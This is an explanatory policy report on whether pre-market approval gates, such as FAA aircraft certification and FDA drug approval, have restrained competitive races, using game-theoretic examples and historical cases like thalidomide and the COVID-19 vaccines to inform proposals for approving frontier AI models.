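# Pre-market approval and whether it restrained industry races

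## What an approval gate is and which industries have one

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a government agency has examined test evidence and agreed to the sale. In the United States, new airliners need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and new medicines need it from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most other products don't need approval. American carmakers had no federal safety regulator until a 1966 law, which still let them sell cars without prior approval. Social media companies also release products without approval. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed requiring approval for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Since June 2026, the US government has in practice reviewed some of these models before release.

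Supporters of such a rule argue partly that AI companies are racing, that a company in a race skimps on safety, and that a regulator who can withhold permission removes the temptation. Aircraft and drugs offer historical evidence on whether approval has this effect, but the best-known episodes are not encouraging. British authorities certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, which then broke up in flight, and the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker later withdrew over heart attacks and strokes.

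In this report, a race is competition in which being first is so profitable that firms are tempted to cut testing or other safety work. The temptation is strongest where testing takes long enough for a firm to lose its lead, and where the harm from a skipped test appears late or falls on others. An approval gate is a rule that bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has examined required test evidence and approved the sale. Restraint means any of the several effects a gate can have on the race.

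### What separates a gate from other rules

Two Harvard researchers, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), give the most careful definition of an approval gate in *An FDA for AI?*, where they call it "approval regulation". A regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Both the testing and the veto are necessary. A town that requires a fee and a form before a shop opens controls entry but learns nothing about the goods. Testing without a veto is also common. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same argument, points out that the FDA inspects food but doesn't, as a rule, decide which new foods may go on sale.

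Tests give the regulator evidence to judge, and the veto gives the firm a reason to run them the way the regulator wants. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision. Critics who measure a gate by how long the paperwork takes therefore overlook most of its cost.

The one substantive difference between Carpenter's draft and the published paper is that the draft refers to experiments before marketing, while the published paper refers to testing before any "subsequent activities". Under the wider wording, a regulator could also control a stage of development, as drug law already does by requiring a company to get permission before it tries a drug on people. For AI, the wider wording would cover internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it.

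Four other tools often get confused with a gate:

- **Self-certification.** The maker declares that its product meets legal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. American cars have worked this way since the 1966 law.
- **Notification.** The firm has to tell the government something, and may then proceed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful AI models to report test results. Carpenter and Ezell class it as a testing and disclosure rule with no approval attached.
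- **Liability.** People whom a product has hurt can sue. Nobody has to examine the product beforehand, and the threat works only as far as the firm expects to be caught and made to pay.
- **Recall.** The regulator or the maker pulls a product, or orders a repair, after it is on sale.

A regulator with a gate usually has some of these tools as well. The FDA can demand a new warning label or take a drug off the market, so an approval is reversible.

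If the regulator does nothing, a product stays off the market under an approval gate but goes on sale under any of the other arrangements. This difference helps classify doubtful cases.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The aviation industry supported the first American approval gate for aircraft. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first federal aviation regulator, businesses that had invested in air transport pushed for federal safety standards because they believed the young industry needed them. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, and the first regulations followed on 31 December. *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* records that the Buhl company applied for a certificate for its Airster, a three-seat open biplane, on 31 January 1927 and received it about eight weeks later, on 29 March. By January 1930 the government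 had certified 287 types, according to another FAA biography of MacCracken. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type now takes five to nine years, and that amending a certificate to cover a reworked version of an existing type takes three to five.

Type certification is the FAA's finding that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, which the following steps summarize.

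**Application.** The maker briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies. The current regulations, in the online eCFR, require little more than a three-view drawing and preliminary data at this point. The application mainly determines which safety rules the aircraft must meet, normally those in force on the day the maker applies. For an airliner, the application lasts five years unless the FAA agrees at the outset to a longer period. A maker who overruns can get an extension, but the aircraft must then meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued, which may be newer than the rules it started with.

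The FAA sets the **certification basis**, the list of rules that a particular design must satisfy. If the existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes "special conditions" meant to give the same level of safety. The maker can argue for exemptions or show that another measure protects passengers equally well. This step is important because a hazard left out of the basis may never get its own test.

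**Plans, analysis and ground tests.** For each rule, the maker drafts a plan to show compliance by test, calculation, inspection or simulation, and the FAA judges whether the method is sound. The maker then builds prototypes, supplies engineering data and safety assessments, and runs ground tests, while the FAA inspects the prototypes for conformity. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also requires the maker to check that materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the design, because otherwise the aircraft tested might differ from the one sold.

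**Flight tests.** The FAA issues an authorization and oversees the flying. The maker has to correct whatever goes wrong.

**Certificate.** The maker signs a statement that the design complies with the FAA's requirements. Before certifying the design, the FAA must find that it meets those requirements, or that other factors make up for any it misses, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. The FAA can therefore refuse a design that satisfies every specific rule if it finds a feature unsafe. A separate production certificate lets the maker build copies, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

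The statute on aircraft certification contains both parts of Carpenter and Ezell's definition. Under the United States Code (2019), the head of the FAA issues a type certificate after finding that the aircraft is properly designed and performs properly. The head of the FAA must also conduct the tests needed for safety or require the applicant to conduct them.

The FAA hands parts of its examining to qualified employees of the manufacturer, as federal law allows, in an arrangement called delegated certification. The agency's own certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff for nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country. The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves, and legally that is correct, because the manufacturer's employees act on the agency's behalf and under its oversight. The distinction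 is less clear in practice. In September 2022 the FAA began requiring companies with delegated powers to investigate and report every allegation that managers had interfered with these employees, which suggests that the pressure on them was real.

A certificate holder's obligations continue after the sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2021) requires the holder to report a listed failure, such as an engine failure or a structural defect, within 24 hours of determining that it occurred. A false statement in a test report is grounds for refusing or revoking the certificate.

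### How the FDA approves a drug

Drug approval begins before human trials. After laboratory and animal studies, a company must file an investigational new drug application containing the animal results, manufacturing information and the plan for each study. According to *Step 3*, part of an FDA guide for patients, the agency has 30 days to review the application. It can then let the trial go ahead or impose a "clinical hold". The FDA says holds are rare and that it more often sends comments. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a recent proposal for outside institutions to help companies develop and review the plans for first trials in humans.

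Trials in people then run in three phases:

| Phase | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safe dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More safety data, design of the next trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Benefit, and rarer or slower side effects | About 25 to 30% |

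Roughly six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass every stage, based on multiplying the figures in the last column.

The company then submits a new drug application, the file of trial and manufacturing evidence on which the FDA bases its decision. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must contain every study, including any done abroad, and the proposed label. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review, and then six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each review their own part. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, manipulated or withheld data, and others inspect the factory. A senior official makes the decision.

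The FDA explains that every drug has side effects, and that a drug counts as safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. If the reviewers are not persuaded, the agency sends the company a "complete response letter" describing the problems. The company can then supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or withdraw.

The amount of evidence required for approval can change even while the approval gate remains in law. The FDA's patient guide still says that a developer must have adequate data from two large controlled trials. But in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. For some serious illnesses, the FDA also grants "accelerated approval" based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a lower level of virus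 in the blood, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later.

After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of harm and may require more trials. This stage, called post-market surveillance, is weaker than the one before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further research. One plausible reason is that the companies already had their approval. The FDA can still withdraw an approval, but that is far more drastic than delaying one.

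The United States introduced its approval gate for drugs in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. In 1937 a toxic medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred Americans. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required manufacturers for the first time to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The agency had 60 days to act on an application, and if it failed to do so, according to the FDA's history, the application automatically became approved. The regulator could therefore block a drug only within that period, which put the 1938 law somewhere between a notification rule and a full gate. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962, required the FDA's explicit approval before a company could sell a drug. The company also had to prove that the drug worked as well as that it was safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical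 studies.

### The four industries compared

| Industry | Who decides that the product may go on sale | On what evidence | When a regulator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | The FAA, with makers' staff carrying out part of the review | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests against an agreed set of rules | Before sale, with reports of failures afterwards |
| New drugs | The FDA | Animal studies, human trials and manufacturing data | Before sale, with surveillance afterwards |
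| Cars before the 1966 law | The maker | Whatever tests the maker chose to run | No federal safety check; lawsuits after harm |
| Cars since the 1966 law | The maker, who declares that the car meets federal standards | The maker's own tests and analysis | After sale, through spot tests and recalls |
| Social media | The company | Its own experiments and usage data | No check before release; lawsuits and enforcement afterwards |

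Of the four industries in the table, only aircraft and drugs have a gate. The industries also differ in other ways that affect how careful companies are, so the table is not an experiment with two treated industries and two controls. An air crash, for example, is sudden and public and frightens customers away from the maker, which gives an aircraft company reasons for care that a social media company lacks, regardless of the law. Cars allow a before-and-after comparison within one industry, but the change in 1966 was from no federal standards to standards with self-certification. That comparison can show what rules without a gate achieved, but not what a gate would have added.

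### What "restrained" can mean

People who say that approval restrained an industry may have any of four effects in mind, and these can come apart.

A later launch is the easiest effect to measure and the least informative. If a finished application waits a year because the agency has too few reviewers, the product launches a year late and nobody has learned anything new about it. Such a delay slows a race without making it safer, unless the firm or its rivals use the time well.

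More testing before sale is closer to what advocates of a gate want. This means trials, test flights or analyses beyond those the firm would have run anyway. Firms would usually run some, since an aircraft maker would test-fly a new airliner even if no law required it.

More testing does not necessarily mean fewer shortcuts. A company can run every test the regulator requires and still rush other work, or describe a worrying result in a way that discourages questions. Evidence about shortcuts tends to come from internal documents and accident investigations, so it exists mainly for products that went wrong.

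Reducing harm is the effect that matters most, but it is also the hardest to attribute to an approval gate. Flying, for example, became safer over decades in which engines, radar and pilot training all improved. Harm can also fall without the race slowing, if the tests catch the dangerous designs.

A gate might achieve one of these effects without the others, so a claim that approval "worked" or failed is unclear unless the writer names the effect.

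### Why an approved failure proves less than it seems to

The Comet and Vioxx both passed an approval gate and still killed people. We can't conclude from these cases that the gates did nothing, because the public sees only the products that were approved.

A list of approved products that failed doesn't show how many dangerous products the regulator stopped. Suppose companies design twenty dangerous products and the regulator stops fifteen. The other five reach the market with official approval and cause disasters. If companies had designed only five dangerous products and the regulator had stopped none, the public would have seen the same five disasters, even though the gate caught three-quarters of the dangerous products in the first case and none in the second.

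An approval gate can stop or change products in several ways. The regulator turns some down, and the company withdraws the application. Other products are altered before they reach the market, as when an aircraft maker fixes a fault found in a flight test before the aircraft carries passengers. The largest group is probably products that are never submitted for approval, because the company reads its own trial results, expects a refusal and stops. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the public, and often the regulator, sees little of drugs that fail before launch.

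Not every abandoned product counts as a success for approval. More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials drop out, but many do so because they do not work or would not sell, and a sensible company would have dropped some of those without a regulator. Some of the lost products may also have been good ones. The failure of an approved product is also evidence about whether the gate restrained the race, but the strength of that evidence depends on the cause. If investigators find that the maker skipped a test because a rival was close, and that the regulator accepted the omission, that is direct evidence against the claim of restraint, while a hazard that no engineer of the time understood is much weaker evidence.

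The public occasionally hears of a rejected product, usually because another country allowed it. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, became widely known because it went on sale in Western Europe and caused birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the market in the United States, and the FDA's history calls the American disaster "narrowly averted". She did this under the 1938 law, before the FDA's explicit approval became compulsory, so even under this weaker gate, a reviewer could choose to stop a dangerous drug. The thalidomide application was one of some 13,000 that the agency had received by 1962.

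## The case that approval restrains races

People who think approval restrains races argue that a careful firm loses sales if it spends a year on tests that its rival skips, and that it no longer has this disadvantage if the law makes every firm run the tests. They add that a regulator with a veto can make a firm do more testing than it would choose to do, and that a firm with more products on the way has reason to keep the regulator's trust.

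Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe the problem that approval is meant to solve. Suppose several companies are developing similar systems, and each would rather come first than second and second than third. A company that cuts safety work to go faster improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. The companies finish in roughly the same places as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. This argument depends on there being a real advantage to coming first. Askell and colleagues don't take that advantage for granted, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from how the market responds.

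Firms that are losing may be the most tempted to cut corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a stylized race in which players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This result is suggestive at most, because it came from exploratory analysis and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it.

### A race between two firms

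A small example shows how approval could change the incentives. Two firms are developing the same kind of product. The first to sell earns 100, and if they tie, each earns 50. Full testing costs 10. A firm that skips it gets to market sooner but expects to lose 20 through lawsuits, recalls and lost customers. The table shows one firm's profit.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
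| Firm tests fully | 40 | −10 |
| Firm skips testing | 80 | 30 |

A firm earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does. It earns 80 instead of 40 if the rival tests, and 30 instead of −10 if the rival skips. Both firms therefore skip and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had tested. The public's losses are additional, because the 20 covers only what the firm expects to pay.

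Now add a regulator that catches a firm skipping the tests with probability *q* and bars it from selling. A barred firm earns nothing and loses nothing. Against a rival that tests fully, skipping now yields 80 × (1 − *q*) on average, while testing still yields 40. Testing is the better reply when

80 × (1 − *q*) < 40, or *q* > 1/2.

A firm may also fear that its rival will skip testing. If the regulator catches each firm independently, testing then yields 100*q* − 10 and skipping yields (1 − *q*) × (30 + 50*q*), so testing is the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.4. This threshold is lower than the one half that applies when the rival tests, because a firm that tests has the whole market whenever the regulator stops its rival. Above one half, testing is better whatever the rival does, so neither firm has to trust the other to test.

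Raising the prize doesn't weaken the approval requirement. If the first seller earns 1,000 and a tie gives 500 each, a firm that skips testing while its rival tests makes 980, and each firm makes 490 if both test, so the threshold is still one half. A fine, however, has to grow with the prize, because a fined firm keeps its sales. With a one-in-two chance of being caught, a fine of 80 is just enough to remove the temptation to skip testing in the original example, but the larger prize requires a fine of 980. This supports the complaint in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that large technology companies budget for fines as an ordinary expense. The institute argues that a regulator's power and a company's incentive to comply both peak just before a product goes on sale.

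Approval restrains a race less when more firms compete. If four firms would split the 100 in a tie, each firm that tests makes only 15, and to deter any one firm from skipping the tests alone, the regulator has to catch it more than 81% of the time. Formal models of AI races generally support this, though not uniformly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one model in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed, and another in which two firms stop racing altogether if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough.

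Whether *q* is above one half in practice depends on the shortcut. A drug company that files no large trial will almost certainly be caught, since the reviewers can see that it is missing. A company that runs the trial but plays down a worrying result is much more likely to escape detection. The example therefore gives more reason to expect extra testing than an end to shortcuts.

### How a veto produces more testing

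In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. As results come in, both revise their estimate of how likely the product is to be good, and the company decides when to stop the research.

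Suppose the regulator counts approving a good drug as a gain of 1 and approving a bad drug as a loss of 3. It breaks even when the drug has a 75% chance of being good. If the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops research at 75%, because that is enough for approval. If the regulator can instead demand more evidence, it requires more than 75%, since it benefits from the additional research and doesn't pay for it.

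Henry and Ottaviani match these arrangements to American history. The take-it-or-leave-it version resembles the early twentieth century, when a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs on whatever evidence the makers supplied. The second resembles the 1938 law. They suggest that after 1962 the FDA could also commit to a standard before research began. In the model, a regulator with that power sets a somewhat lower standard than it otherwise would, because a company keeps researching for longer when it can see a reachable target.

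A veto also makes the company abandon doubtful drugs sooner, because approval requires more evidence and each extra study costs money. Some of those drugs would have turned out to be good. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive, companies give up earlier than is best for society, and that leaving them more control can then be better. Their model therefore supports the claim that approval increases testing of promising products, but does not show that the increase is always worthwhile.

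In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. Quality in their model works like the chance that a single test succeeds. Suppose the regulator requires an estimated quality of at least 44%, and the firm has either a strong product, which it privately rates at 43%, or a weak one, which it rates at 29%. One successful test raises the strong product's estimate to 50%, which is enough to deserve approval. The weak product needs two successes, because the first raises its estimate only to 37.5% and the second to just over 44%. Without the regulator's veto, the firm would sell either product untested, since any sale brings in money and tests cost money.

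The regulator sees the test results but doesn't know whether a product is strong or weak. If strong and weak products start out equally common, those with one success average 45%. That is above the standard for approval, so the regulator approves them all, including the two in five that are weak and that it would have refused had it known what the firm knew. Carpenter and Ting conclude that a veto can keep the worst products from being submitted but can't reliably screen out those just below the standard. A regulator may therefore approve products that fail even when the approval process is working as well as it can.

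They also assembled records on thousands of experimental drugs. Companies had submitted 2,789 of the 16,723 with reliable clinical histories, about one in six, to the FDA. The rest had been dropped or were still unresolved. This is consistent with companies screening their own products before filing, though not always because of the regulator.

Both models include only one firm. They explain why a veto leads a company without rivals to do more testing, and the claim about races comes from combining them with something like the two-firm example. A company with a rival loses more from each month of delay, and if it can't avoid the required trial, it may try to save time elsewhere, for instance in how it designs the trial or reports the results. In both models, the company has little opportunity to do this because the regulator observes the research as it happens.

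The strictness of the requirement also matters. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its system. It finds that moderate safety rules can raise investment in safety, but overly strict ones may drive the provider out of the market.

### Why a firm wants the regulator's trust

A drug company usually has several products in development, and the newest tend to earn the most because of patents. Carpenter and Ezell argue that even a profitable company therefore has strong reasons to behave well, because a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. In the two-firm example, if a firm caught skipping tests also lost 20 on later products, testing would be the better reply to a careful rival when *q* is above 0.4 instead of 0.5.

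This argument is weaker for a start-up with a single product, which has no later application to protect. It also assumes that regulators reward good conduct, which an earlier model in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) gives some reason to doubt. In that model, a regulator may act faster on applications from a familiar firm even if the firm's safety reputation is below average, because the regulator already knows what to expect from the firm and learns less by waiting.

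Carpenter's model also predicts faster approval for the first drugs to treat a disease than for later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better. Organized patients press hardest when they have no treatment, and a regulator that responds to them gives early entrants an extra reward. Approval could then make arriving first more valuable, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

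### Thalidomide in Europe and America

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative and remedy for morning sickness. West Germany had no effective drug laws at the time, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The drug eventually reached 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that advertisements called it completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. That month, the German physician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born without arms. Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young, and at least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations.

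*Safety in treatment*, a review of medicines used in pregnancy, recounts that Frances Kelsey refused to authorize thalidomide in the United States because she was concerned about the lack of safety data. The drug did not go on sale there at the time, but American doctors handed out samples that the company had supplied for testing. The FDA later attributed 17 births of affected children to thalidomide.

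Thalidomide is about as close as drug history comes to a comparison of the same product with and without pre-market approval, and the difference in harm was enormous. Some of that difference may have had other causes. West Germans consumed a lot of medicines, for instance, and the country's scientists and clinicians communicated poorly. But the drug could not have done comparable damage in America without being sold there.

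Kelsey could withhold approval of thalidomide because the evidence of safety was inadequate, without having to prove that the drug caused birth defects. While she waited for more safety evidence, evidence of harm arrived from Europe. American families were protected partly because European families had already been harmed. If every country had waited, discovering the danger would have depended on somebody running the right test, which is less certain. The case is better evidence that approval reduces harm than that it slows a race, since there is little sign that Grünenthal skipped tests for fear of a competitor.

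### The COVID-19 vaccine race

In 2020 there was clearly a race for a COVID-19 vaccine. On 11 August, Russia approved Sputnik V, developed by the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, after early trials in 76 people and before its large trial had begun. In the United States, President Trump was talking about having a vaccine ready before the 3 November election.

On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after a large trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. On 6 October the FDA published guidance asking for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose, so that side effects had time to appear. It authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. These were emergency authorizations, which require less evidence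 than full approval, but neither vaccine could be distributed without one.

The length of the delay depends on what one counts. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied on 20 November once it had enough safety data, and received authorization three weeks later. Moderna also took about a month from its first results to authorization. A month is therefore a fair estimate of the delay from the follow-up rule and the review together, though it may be low because Pfizer had dropped an earlier look at its results after discussions with the FDA. The gap from Russia's approval was four months, most of it spent on the large trials, and the companies would probably have run some of that testing anyway. Even a month's delay was serious when thousands of people were dying every day.

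Interim results from Sputnik V's large trial, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, put its efficacy at 91.6%. Russia took a risk that seems to have turned out well, so its decision can't serve as an example of a skipped test leading to disaster. But when Russia approved the vaccine, nobody had the evidence to know how it would turn out.

Russia also required approval, but the requirement could hardly restrain the race because the health ministry that approved the vaccine also oversaw the institute that had developed it.

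The most likely reading is that the American companies wanted the FDA's requirement to hold and that its existence gave them something definite to promise. Their pledge relied on regulators' standards. Each company was promising not to be the only one to skip the requirement, as in the two-firm example, at a time when many people feared that political pressure would weaken the FDA's veto. The better alternative explanation is public distrust, since a vaccine that people refuse to take is worth little, and the companies made their pledge four weeks before the FDA published the two-month rule. Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation, because the government had shielded vaccine makers from most liability. The government had also ordered doses in advance, which made waiting cheaper.

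### Did aviation avoid a race to the bottom?

Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation found little evidence that competition was overwhelming safety, according to a summary by Gupta (2020), *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*. Airlines compete fiercely on thin margins, which gives them and their suppliers a reason to rush into automation that cuts costs. But Hunt, drawing partly on interviews with practitioners, found that firms were using AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, while holding back from giving it control of the aircraft. Hunt's preliminary conclusion was that aviation had a gentle race to the top on safety.

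Some of this caution looks like an effect of certification. Firms were reluctant to deploy the technology commercially until regulators set standards, and the long wait for a certificate delayed any return on their investment. This is better evidence that certification delayed launches than that it prevented a race to the bottom, because aviation firms had several other reasons to be careful.

Passengers' fear can also restrain aircraft manufacturers. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. They evidently believed that any talk of unsafe aircraft would drive customers away from the whole industry. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a certified aircraft, led to large fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to the company's reputation. Any manufacturer can foresee such losses without a regulator.

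Insurers may add to the pressure by charging risky firms more or refusing to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and others in which they underpriced risk to win business. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers add less when a product harms its own users, because liability and the market already push the maker toward care. Air crashes mostly harm the aircraft's own users, which implies that aircraft makers would take considerable care even without certification.

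The industry also learns from its mistakes unusually well. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) emphasizes anonymous reporting without punishment, and the pooling of data so that analysts can spot danger before an accident. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. That low risk can't all be due to the certification of new designs, since much of the reporting concerns how people fly and maintain aircraft already in service.

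In Hunt's evidence, however, military aviation appeared even more conservative about automation than commercial aviation, although the armed forces don't sell tickets and largely approve their own aircraft. The caution may therefore come partly from engineers and pilots who know how dangerous a failure in flight is.

Askell and colleagues reach a similar view of the drug industry. They think drug companies most plausibly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make unsafe products expensive. On that account, approval alone doesn't explain either industry's record.

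Pre-market approval probably adds more restraint where harm is delayed or hard to trace than it does in aviation, where news of a crash spreads within hours and manufacturers already have a great deal to fear. Grünenthal also had a reputation to lose, but it sold thalidomide for four years because the harm appeared months after a woman took the pills and doctors were slow to find the cause.

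## The case that races continue through the approval process

Skeptics argue that requiring approval only changes what firms race for, from the first sale to the first approval. Being first is still profitable, so firms press for faster review, choose the legal route that requires the least evidence, and try to influence the people who decide.

To see how this could happen, suppose the regulator in the earlier two-firm example catches every skipped test, so both firms test fully and earn 40 each. Now suppose either firm can spend 20 to get a quicker decision. If only one does, it takes the whole market and earns 100 − 10 − 20 = 70, while its rival earns −10. If both do, they tie again and earn 20 each. Paying is better whatever the rival does, so both pay and end up worse off than if neither had. The firms no longer race to skip tests, but they now race to get through review. Whether the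 public loses depends on how the money is used. If it funds extra reviewers, for example, decisions could be faster without being less careful.

### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) is the classic account of why regulators might favor the companies they oversee. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for the industry's benefit. As ProMarket (2021) explains, the argument depends on who can organize. A few companies with a lot at stake can lobby, finance campaigns and offer jobs to former officials, while millions of consumers, each with little at stake, mostly don't organize and know less about the rules. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that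 Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

Regulatory capture could speed up a race or slow it down. Companies might use their influence to get approval quickly, or they might want strict requirements because these keep rivals out. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of the FDA's requirements far better than small innovators can. Requirements that shut out small firms may well slow a race, but for reasons that have little to do with safety.

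Stigler's claim is too sweeping, and a later ProMarket assessment lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. The aviation industry's support for federal standards in the 1920s fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that frightened passengers would not fly. Companies can also influence a review without lobbying. At Boeing, the company's own employees carried out part of the FAA's review. Critics need evidence about particular decisions to show that regulatory capture weakened an approval process.

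### The user-fee law and its deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay application fees in exchange for faster reviews. The FDA uses the fees to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The original target for a standard application was 12 months. Congress shortened it to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month target for "priority" drugs, which included Vioxx. The FDA aims to meet these targets for 90% of new drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

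The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so the law doesn't force it to approve anything. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA would put part of its budget at risk if it kept missing its targets. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics saw a conflict of interest in making the FDA so dependent on the industry's money.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. They collected approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a previously unapproved active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn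 for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true difference could have been modest or very large.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs approved at other times are an unusual comparison group. Carpenter conceded some of the errors the FDA had found, but replied that the agency's records also contained mistakes and that the conclusion still held. In the revised figures, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs later had severe safety problems. That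 is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably.

Drugs with difficult applications might take longer to review and have more problems later, whether or not there is a deadline. That would explain why near-deadline drugs did worse than drugs approved early, but not why, in the original study, they also did worse than drugs that received extra time. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a deadline can make a regulator careless, but the small numbers and the dispute over the data keep it from being strong evidence.

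There is better evidence that companies value faster review. Congress rewards firms that develop drugs for certain neglected needs, such as tropical diseases, with a voucher for faster review of another drug. Firms may sell these vouchers, and the highest price was $350 million, according to the law firm Skadden's *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (2025). Pink Sheet's *Priority Review Vouchers Post Lower Average Approval Times Than Priority NMEs* puts the average saving at 3.9 months compared with a standard review. At that average, the buyer paid about $90 million for each month saved. Some of that price may reflect the extra months of sales rather than fear of a rival.

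### The 510(k) route for medical devices

Premarket approval, the full route to market for a medical device, requires evidence that the device is safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials. The 510(k) route requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA then "clears" the device rather than approving it. The company may have to supply laboratory or performance tests but seldom needs a clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can use the De Novo route.

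Almost all AI-enabled devices, such as software that flags a possible tumor on a scan, reach the market through 510(k). The software vendor IntuitionLabs tabulated the FDA's list on 5 September 2026 and found that 1,553 of 1,614 devices (96.2%) had used this route. Another 40 had used De Novo, and about 20 had used other routes. The FDA cautions that the list isn't comprehensive. 510(k) is also quicker than De Novo, as well as easier. Among machine-learning devices authorized in 2024, the median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 days under De Novo.

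In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that Congress designed 510(k) to spare companies safety and efficacy testing, and that substantial equivalence makes little sense for machine-learned systems. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, 510(k) keeps the regulator's veto but weakens the testing that should inform it. A company may compare its device with a predicate that another company had compared with a still older device. After several such comparisons, the newest product can be very different from any device tested in patients.

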